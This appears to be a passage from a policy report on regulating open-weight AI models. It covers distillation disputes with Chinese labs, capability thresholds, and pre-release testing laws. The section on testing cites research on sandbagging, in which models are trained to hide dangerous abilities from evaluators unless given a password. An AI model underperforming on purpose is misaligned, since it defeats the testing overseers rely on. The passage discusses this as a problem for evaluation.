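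How much this matters depends on which models China already has. Amazon Ergo is weaker than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its publication gave the Chinese army little that it could not get from Kimi. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, the army would get a better model than any Chinese company has released. This is a serious argument against publishing American models at the frontier, but it barely applies to American models that are weaker than the best Chinese ones.

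Another concern is that American companies that use Chinese models may help a Chinese developer improve by giving it money and data. Open weights lower this risk. Customers of Moonshot's API send it money and prompts it can learn from, but a company that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro sends no prompts and pays only if the licence requires it.

### The distillation allegations

American officials and companies say that China gets most of its help from distilling closed American models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The three companies bought access through resellers, one of which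 ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary requests.

Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Such specific claims are hard to dismiss, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic published totals, descriptions and one approximate prompt rather than the account records.

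OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek to a House committee, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In April, Kratsios signed a White House memorandum on the subject, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, would list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in late June of the largest such campaign yet.

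The launch of Kimi K3 turned this into a public quarrel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", pointing out that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15.

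Xian's joke is a good reply to the claim that Kimi K3 owes its capabilities to Fable 5, though some people had access to Fable in June, before the government stopped its distribution. The joke doesn't address the wider charge of distillation. Anthropic had accused Moonshot five months earlier of distilling older Claude models, which could easily have contributed to K3. By "watermarks", Bessent may have meant that some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. This suggests that their training data included Claude's writing, but it doesn't show how much they learned from it.

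### How much ability distillation transfers

The strongest evidence that distillation matters is a delay at Z.ai, which planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 and missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, as The Business Times reports. This evidence is thin, since it rests on one anonymous source and Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

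Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of comparable examples. He concludes that the data Moonshot and MiniMax obtained could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

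Distilled answers are most useful early in post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The model imitates worked solutions until it can make a fair attempt at a new kind of task. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it tries many problems that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. Those attempts have to come from the model being trained, so Claude cannot supply them. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says the real leaps in ability come from reinforcement learning. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models because that is much cheaper than hiring experts to write examples. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that distillation is losing importance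 as reinforcement learning grows.

Amodei gives distillation more weight, arguing in his July statement for Anthropic that it takes much less computing power than training from scratch and so partly defeats American limits on chip sales. He thinks it can bring China to within a few months of the frontier, though not past it. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the White House memorandum also concedes that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation permanently would be a temporary setback, affecting independent labs more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

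Distillation therefore probably saves some Chinese labs months of work, and nobody has shown that they could not do without it.

### Fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, finds that the law gives little support for calling distillation theft, as much of the American rhetoric does. Copyright requires a human author, and a model's answers generally have none. Patents protect inventions, and collecting a model's answers does not copy an invention. Trade secrets must be secret, and Anthropic shows Claude's answers to anyone with an account. Distillation is also common in America. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had at least partly distilled OpenAI's models.

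Sokhansanj and Fedasiuk both think the government should target the deception instead. Using false identities to regain access to a service after being removed may break American computer-crime law, whereas merely violating the terms of service generally does not. Fedasiuk would sanction labs for industrial-scale fraud but keep distillation itself legal, because a ban would be unenforceable and would protect two or three frontier companies while harming everyone else. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects even to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it could discredit a technique that universities and small companies need.

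If they are right, the dispute gives little support to restrictions on open weights. If Moonshot trained a model using a thousand false accounts and a shipment of smuggled chips, the fraud and smuggling would be equally wrong whether it published the weights or kept them private, and stopping Americans from using the model would undo neither. Anthropic argued in February that publication makes matters worse, because distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and anyone can use a published model. But this is the misuse argument, and it applies equally to a dangerous model that a company trained honestly.

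An American restriction on publication would help more directly if American companies were otherwise going to publish their best models. Chinese labs could distil from those models without false accounts, and Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from.

### A secret model, or the world market

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This fear has little to do with open weights. The most dangerous model, he writes in the Anthropic statement, may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Barring American companies from using Kimi would not prevent this. He would keep advanced chips out of China and crack down on smuggling and large-scale distillation.

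This seems right, though limited. Publication also lets American officials see Chinese progress they would otherwise miss. CAISI could study GLM-5.2 on its own servers only because Z.ai had released it. But the view is incomplete, because a lab that publishes one model may withhold a better one.

Opponents of restriction also argue that barring American open-weight models would cede the world market to Chinese ones. If Washington restricted Amazon's models, they argue, a developer in Jakarta who wants weights to run and modify would download Kimi, a Chinese model, and build her tools and customer base around it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan relies on the same reasoning. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, goes further and says American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones.

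Some evidence suggests that American open models can compete. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads from Hugging Face as gpt-oss had at the same age, and only 10% as many as DeepSeek-R1. These figures imply that OpenAI's gpt-oss had at least twice as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek-R1, the most famous Chinese open model. Downloads are a crude measure, though, and gpt-oss comes in a small version that many more people can run.

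The argument's strength depends on which American models a restriction would cover. If it covered only models stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would not affect Amazon Ergo or any other American open-weight model published so far, but it would stop an American company from overtaking Moonshot in open-weight models. If it also covered Ergo, the developer in Jakarta would lose the best American alternative, with almost no loss to the Chinese army.

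## Where the capability threshold is set

The misuse argument supports restricting only models above some level of ability, so a law has to say which models those are. Danger is hard to measure, so most lawmakers instead use the computation used in training, the number of parameters (another word for weights), the developer's revenue, or the model's place in a ranking. These are all somewhat related to danger, but whether a model is above the threshold often depends on which measure is chosen.

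### The numbers in current rules

The European Union has the lowest of the main compute thresholds. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

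California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. SB 53 also puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

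The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the New York and Illinois texts also set the threshold at 10²⁶. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, uses the same threshold but exempts developers with revenue of $50 million or less. None of these American texts forbids developers to publish weights. They mostly require developers to disclose how they manage risks and to report serious incidents.

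China's October draft would restrict exports of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or is "globally leading" in ability. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates the draft's definition of that phrase as the "global top 10 on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export". The draft would also restrict exports of models trained on data that China classes as important, and ban exports of those trained on its "core data".

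The three tests cover different models. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article on the draft (荣, 2026), reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft would not cover that model, because DeepSeek has already published it, but would cover a new one of the same size and rank.

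### A worked example

A common approximation for training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters that work on each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Learning from the error takes about 4 more, 2 to trace the error back through the network and 2 to work out how to adjust the parameter.

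In many large models, N is much smaller than the total number of parameters. These models are "mixtures of experts", which consist of many blocks and send each token through only a few of them. Suppose a developer builds one with 2 trillion parameters in total, of which 50 billion are active for any given token, and trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Then

C = 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

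The model falls below the European and Californian thresholds but meets China's parameter test. If all 2 trillion parameters had been active, the same training would have taken 40 times as much computation and exceeded every threshold. The table compares the example with two real models from 2024.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND, in FLOP | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
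|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
| The example | 2 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes |
| The example with every parameter active | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

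The example's proportions are realistic. LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters and about 48 billion active per token, according to 快科技's *全国产算力跑通！零NVIDIA含量* (2026). By the same formula, Meituan could train it on about 35 trillion tokens before crossing the European threshold and about 350 trillion before crossing the Californian one.

The formula is approximate. It leaves out the extra computation needed to process long documents, and it was more accurate when developers used nearly all their computation for predicting text. Reinforcement learning now takes a growing share. Another 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning would put the example over the European threshold but still far below the Californian one.

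### Ability without the compute

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and was trained with less than a tenth of the compute, yet it beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. The European presumption would apply to Llama 3.1 405B but not to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model, R1, on V3.

Better algorithms explain much of this. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance level halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). If that pace has continued, developers in December 2026 need about a 25th of the compute they needed for the same performance in October 2023, when Biden set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP then would now take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below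 even the European threshold. The example trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would match a 2023 model trained with more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That calculation extrapolates an uncertain estimate three years beyond its data. Across the confidence interval, the saving could be anywhere from about 6-fold to about 170-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. Its tests of individual innovations on small models, combined with a survey of others, explain less than a hundredfold gain, out of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest seems to have come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so small models have probably improved more slowly than the eight-month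 figure suggests. Still, even a sixfold saving is enough to bring a model from well above a compute threshold to well below it.

Distillation makes the problem worse because the student model's compute total leaves out the computation that trained the teacher model. Lambert's highest estimate for what Moonshot and MiniMax took from Claude was 400 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Even if Claude had a trillion active parameters (Anthropic does not publish the count), generating those tokens would have taken 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

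In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with large-scale reinforcement learning and distilled R1 into another by training it on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. On a mathematics competition, the first copy got 47% of the problems right and the distilled copy got 73%. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. But a regulator can enforce such a clause only if it can find out where the training data came from, and the dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard that is.

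Users can also make a model more capable after training has finished, by letting it reason longer before it answers or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the attempt that works. On AISI's small simulated network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting in at least once. The training compute is the same however many attempts the attacker makes. The host of a closed model can limit how long it runs for each customer, but nobody can impose that limit on a private copy of an open-weight model.

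Compute thresholds still have advantages. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) note that developers can estimate their compute before training begins, and that outsiders can verify the figure to some extent. They recommend using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide what developers must do about them. Hooker (2024) is more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly.

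Heim and Koessler's proposal seems sensible, but a first filter is useful only if it catches nearly every dangerous model. It can flag harmless models too, since testers can clear them afterwards. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is too high because it would miss a model like the one in the example, however good that model was at hacking.

### Parameters, revenue and rank

A parameter count is useful for open-weight models because anyone with the file can check it, while a compute figure depends on the developer's records. But the count is a poor guide to ability. Google's Switch-C, built in 2021, had about 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but almost none of the abilities that worry people today. A parameter test is also easy to avoid. A developer could fall outside China's draft by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters and training for longer, probably with little loss of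 ability.

A developer's revenue indicates whether it can afford lawyers and auditors, so it is a good basis for sparing small companies some paperwork. The state laws use revenue mainly to decide which developers have the heavier duties. The Great American draft goes further by excluding developers with less than $50 million in revenue from its definition of "frontier developer". A well-funded laboratory with no products could therefore train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and publish the weights without meeting the definition.

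This weakness matters more for open weights than for closed models. A company that sells hosted access to a dangerous model will probably soon earn enough to pass the revenue floor, but one that gives the weights away may not. The developer's revenue doesn't affect how much harm an extortionist could do with the downloaded weights.

Rank measures ability more directly than compute or size, and it adjusts automatically as models improve. But a model's rank can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose a Chinese developer's new model ranks ninth in the world on Monday, so exporting its weights that day would meet China's test. If two American companies release better models on Tuesday, the model drops to eleventh. Exporting it on Wednesday would not meet the test, provided the model is also under the other two thresholds, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal as it was on Monday.

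A top-ten test also always covers about ten models, however many are dangerous. Which models it covers depends on whose ranking the government uses and whether the small, medium and large versions of a model count as one entry or three. A general ranking would have made Kimi K3 look more dangerous than it was, because it was much better at coding than at hacking.

### Testing for the danger itself

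A government worried about hacking could test directly whether a model can break into a network. This avoids most of the problems with proxies, because testers can observe the ability regardless of how the model acquired it.

China's draft already includes some definitions of this kind. Alongside the general tests for models, it would restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI and prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, according to the ministry's answers in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). It also sets numerical thresholds for AI agents. 荣 reports that planning technology is covered if it can split a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of them. Technology can also qualify if it coordinates 60 or more agents at once or uses 200 or more outside tools, and each of these criteria has its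 own accuracy requirement. How much ability these figures indicate depends on the tasks in the test, since an agent that books 20 train tickets has very different abilities from one that carries out a 20-step cyberattack.

Chance can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If a law restricted any model able to complete AISI's small network in at least 30% of attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would just qualify, having done so in three of ten. But three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. To measure the rate to within ten percentage points, testers would need about 80 attempts. That is practical for an automated test, but much less so for a trial in which novices try to carry out laboratory work with a model's help.

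Testers can also miss abilities that someone later brings out, as OpenAI's own researchers did with gpt-oss in biology. A model might even hide what it can do. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Sandbagging* that a developer can train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restores hidden abilities.

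Testers should fine-tune an open-weight model before deciding whether it falls below the threshold, and they should give it good tools and plenty of running time, because attackers will do the same. This reveals much more of what the model can do, but not everything, since techniques invented next year will work on weights published today. Because nobody can recall those weights, there is a good case for setting the threshold somewhat below the level that would be dangerous, although how far below is mostly guesswork.

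### The moving floor in the diffusion rule

All of these tests assess a model by itself or against its rivals. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a January 2025 export rule mainly about chips, instead compared closed models with open-weight ones. It required a licence to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. The Commerce Department also exempted all published weights, judging that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being.

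The exemption for closed models makes some sense, because a foreign army has no reason to steal a closed model if it can download a better one. The rule also let companies fine-tune published models without a licence, as long as the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the operations used in the original training, whichever was higher.

The threshold therefore rose each time a better open-weight model was released. Suppose the rule were in force today, measured power by the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and applied to a closed model that scores 330. The closed model's weights need a licence while the best open-weight model is Amazon Ergo, which scores 323. Once Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, they no longer need one, although the closed model is no safer than before.

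This is circular because the rule was meant to keep powerful weights away from America's rivals, but its reach depended on what open-weight developers chose to publish, and it left them free to publish anything. If one of them had released a dangerous model, the rule would have stopped protecting every closed model that was even slightly less dangerous. Comparing closed models with published ones could show which were no longer worth guarding, but not which models should never be published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well the comparison would have worked in practice.

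Governments could apply the same idea to open-weight models by letting developers publish anything no stronger than the best model already public. This is close to the NTIA's marginal-risk test, and it avoids pointless restrictions. But if every government adopted it without exceptions, the threshold would never rise, because nobody could publish a stronger model. If only the United States adopted it, what American developers could publish would depend on what foreign developers had released. Amazon could release Ergo because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is better, but it would have to hold back a model that scored 340 until Moonshot or another foreign developer released one as strong.

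### A fixed line or a line near the frontier

A more basic choice than which measure to use is whether a government restricts models that reach a fixed level of danger or whichever models are currently close to the best. In December 2026, the two thresholds might cover nearly the same models, but the overlap would soon shrink.

A threshold fixed at the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro would cover only a few models now, but more every month as other developers catch up. If models that run on a consumer graphics card catch up at hacking as quickly as Epoch AI found they do in general, the threshold could cover a student's home project by 2028. That would make sense if such a model still enabled serious attacks, but not if software companies had already fixed the flaws it could exploit.

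A threshold kept near the frontier covers roughly the same number of models each year and stops restricting older ones, so in practice it works like a delay. If a government allowed publication only six months after a closed model had reached the same score, Moonshot would have had to wait until early March 2027 to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by Raschka's figures was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4. Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind on December 3, could be published within a week. Defenders would have at least six months with the best closed models before anyone could download an equivalent.

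A delay of that length may be enough to patch software against hacking, but probably not to develop vaccines against a pandemic virus, which takes much longer. The threshold for biological risk should therefore be fixed and based on tests of a model's biological capabilities. If the concern is helping a rival's army, the threshold should move, because the risk depends on which models the rival already has.

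Existing rules mix fixed thresholds with ones that move with the frontier. The EU's AI Act defines its systemic-risk category as models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, but it uses a fixed number to presume that a model belongs there. China's top-ten test adjusts automatically, and its 2-trillion-parameter line may well rise too, since the ministry says it will remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. In the United States, the Great American draft would have CAISI's director recommend each year, starting by January 2028, whether to update the main definitions, as FPF notes.

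Anyone who updates a compute threshold will have to decide whether it should stay near the frontier or mark a fixed level of danger. The threshold has to rise to stay near the frontier, because developers keep using more compute for training. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for the same abilities, so it has to fall if it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger.

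## Testing or approval before release

Most proposals call for testing rather than a ban when a model crosses a capability threshold. The developer would have to test the model, or let someone else test it, before releasing it to the public. For an open-weight model, this is the last check that can affect every copy.

### From notice to publication

Suppose an American company wants to publish an open-weight model much stronger than Amazon Ergo, and the law requires approval first. A month before the planned release, the company notifies the regulator and hands over a copy of the weights. Testers try the model on simulated networks, ask it about dangerous biology and fine-tune it as an attacker would. The regulator reads their report and approves the release, approves it with conditions or refuses it. If the company gets permission, it uploads the weights and then reports any serious incident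 it hears about.

Few laws include every step, and many require only that the developer run its own tests and publish a summary. Some proposals add outside testers but still let the developer decide whether to release the model. Only a licensing law requires the developer to get permission first.

The effect of a testing requirement depends heavily on what happens if the testers are late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, pointed out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. If the law lets developers release a model once a deadline passes, a late result on a closed model is still useful because the company can restrict or withdraw it, while a late result on an open-weight model mainly helps to warn defenders. It would therefore make sense for open-weight developers to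 wait until the tests are finished, but an understaffed agency could then block a model for a year without finding anything wrong with it.

Most conditions a regulator might attach to approval, such as identity checks or better filters, work only while the developer hosts the model. The conditions that work on open weights are those the developer meets before publication, which could include removing dangerous material from the training data, publishing a weaker version, or giving software companies time to fix the flaws the model has found.

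The best-known dispute over such a condition concerned California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill would have required developers to have the ability to shut a model down fully and promptly before they began training it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if someone could switch those models off. The final text covered only copies under the developer's control, so an open-weight developer could have complied easily, but the requirement would have given no protection against anyone else's copies. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

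The idea has since returned in Congress. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal from Representative Ted Lieu and others that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies. Such an order could stop ChatGPT within hours, but it could not stop copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

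### The European and state laws

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before release, and it places fewer requirements on open models unless they are powerful. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from both, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use, so many open-weight models don't qualify.

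The exemption does not cover models classified as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model above a compute threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but once the weights are published, a recall could do little more than take down the official download page.

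Protecting a model against theft makes little sense if anyone can download it. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, drops its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. As under the American diffusion rule, the capability of open-weight models therefore determines which closed models are covered.

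It seems right to exempt only weaker open models from paperwork, but the Act relies on compute to tell them apart from dangerous ones. An open-source model with DeepSeek-V3's training compute could keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it individually. The Act also does little to regulate people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute, and removing safeguards takes far less than that.

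California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but it requires much less. A frontier developer must publish a report on the model's capabilities and intended uses before or at release. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

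New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for most reports. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the states' move from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

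An open-weight developer can write these reports as easily as Anthropic can. Incident reporting is harder, because Anthropic can see an attack in its own logs, while Amazon might learn of one from the news. The state laws therefore place little burden on open-weight developers but also offer little protection. A company could report truthfully that its model can break into corporate networks, then publish the weights the same day. Neither state requires approval before release, though fear of lawsuits might deter the company.

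### The voluntary federal review

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review before release (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The administration had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the administration's change in position to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities.

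The government's framework for testing AI models is hard to judge because the government has kept the details secret. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the 132 pages the group received revealed very little.

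The review may also be less voluntary than the order suggests, since the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave companies good reason to cooperate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as effectively a licensing system. It also reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

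Hess reported that the review does not cover open-weight models from American companies. If so, the government reviews only the models it could still restrict after release. The exemption probably does little harm while American open-weight models are weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would be hard to defend if an American company were about to publish the world's most capable open-weight model. A sensible exemption would depend on both who made the model and how it compares with those already public.

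### The three bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to replace this informal system. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws, although a draft that Senate negotiators were still working on in September would have done so (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

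The FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which clearly includes publishing weights. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report before or at deployment. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Unlike the earlier Great American draft, the July text does not exempt developers with little revenue from publishing the report.

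Larger companies would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need an assessment by a licensed private organisation. It would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk.

The July text calls for a new risk assessment when a company makes a "substantial modification" to how it offers a model, and gives releasing the weights as an example. If Amazon sold hosted access to a model in March and published the weights in June, it might have to report twice. This is a good rule, because the June release would remove safeguards that the March assessment had probably relied on.

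The same text is less clear about marginal risk. It defines catastrophic risk partly as help with weapons that is "not publicly available", so a developer might argue that Kimi already gives the same help. But the text excludes publicly available information only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, the broad category that includes Kimi. An assessor could reasonably read this as ruling out the Kimi argument, at least for information. Many open-weight releases could depend on how whoever applied the law settled this point.

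The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the July bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development or deployment. For open-weight models, that power is useful only before the weights are released. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have to judge for themselves when a model is unsafe enough to suspend.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. OpenAI had already called for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. An open-weight developer might find approval harder to get than a closed developer would, because it could not promise to monitor users or withdraw the model.

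Licensing also raises the question of who needs approval for modified versions. If every new version of a powerful model needed a licence, a hospital that trained Ergo on its discharge letters might have to apply before sharing the result. But if modified versions were exempt, a developer could get a licence for a harmless version and leave others to make it dangerous. A draft statute by Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, treats anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model as the developer of the new version. This makes the right person responsible, but the people most likely to remove safeguards for criminal purposes won't apply for a licence.

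The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strictest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even the company's own staff could use them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing this early suits open-weight models because evaluators could find a problem while the developer still had time to retrain them.

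Its liability rule could matter even more to open-weight developers. Hashim and colleagues report that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That is fairly simple when the developer runs the model, but suppose a stranger fine-tunes a copy of Ergo, gives it internet access and leaves it running, and it breaks into a bank. If Amazon has to pay, its lawyers may forbid it to publish weights at all, but the bank will probably recover very little if the stranger has to pay instead.

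The announcement of the bill's outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention open weights. It describes emergency powers that would take effect almost at once against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Most other measures would start after 18 months. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind closed ones, they will have passed today's best closed models by then.

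### One test for open and closed models

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The case for this is simple. A virus is no less deadly if the model that helped to make it was free, and a law that tested only closed models would let a developer avoid the test by publishing its weights, the one step that nobody can undo. (Anthropic's own lobbying has been less demanding. It circulated a draft bill in October that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges weaker than the FRONTIER Act.)

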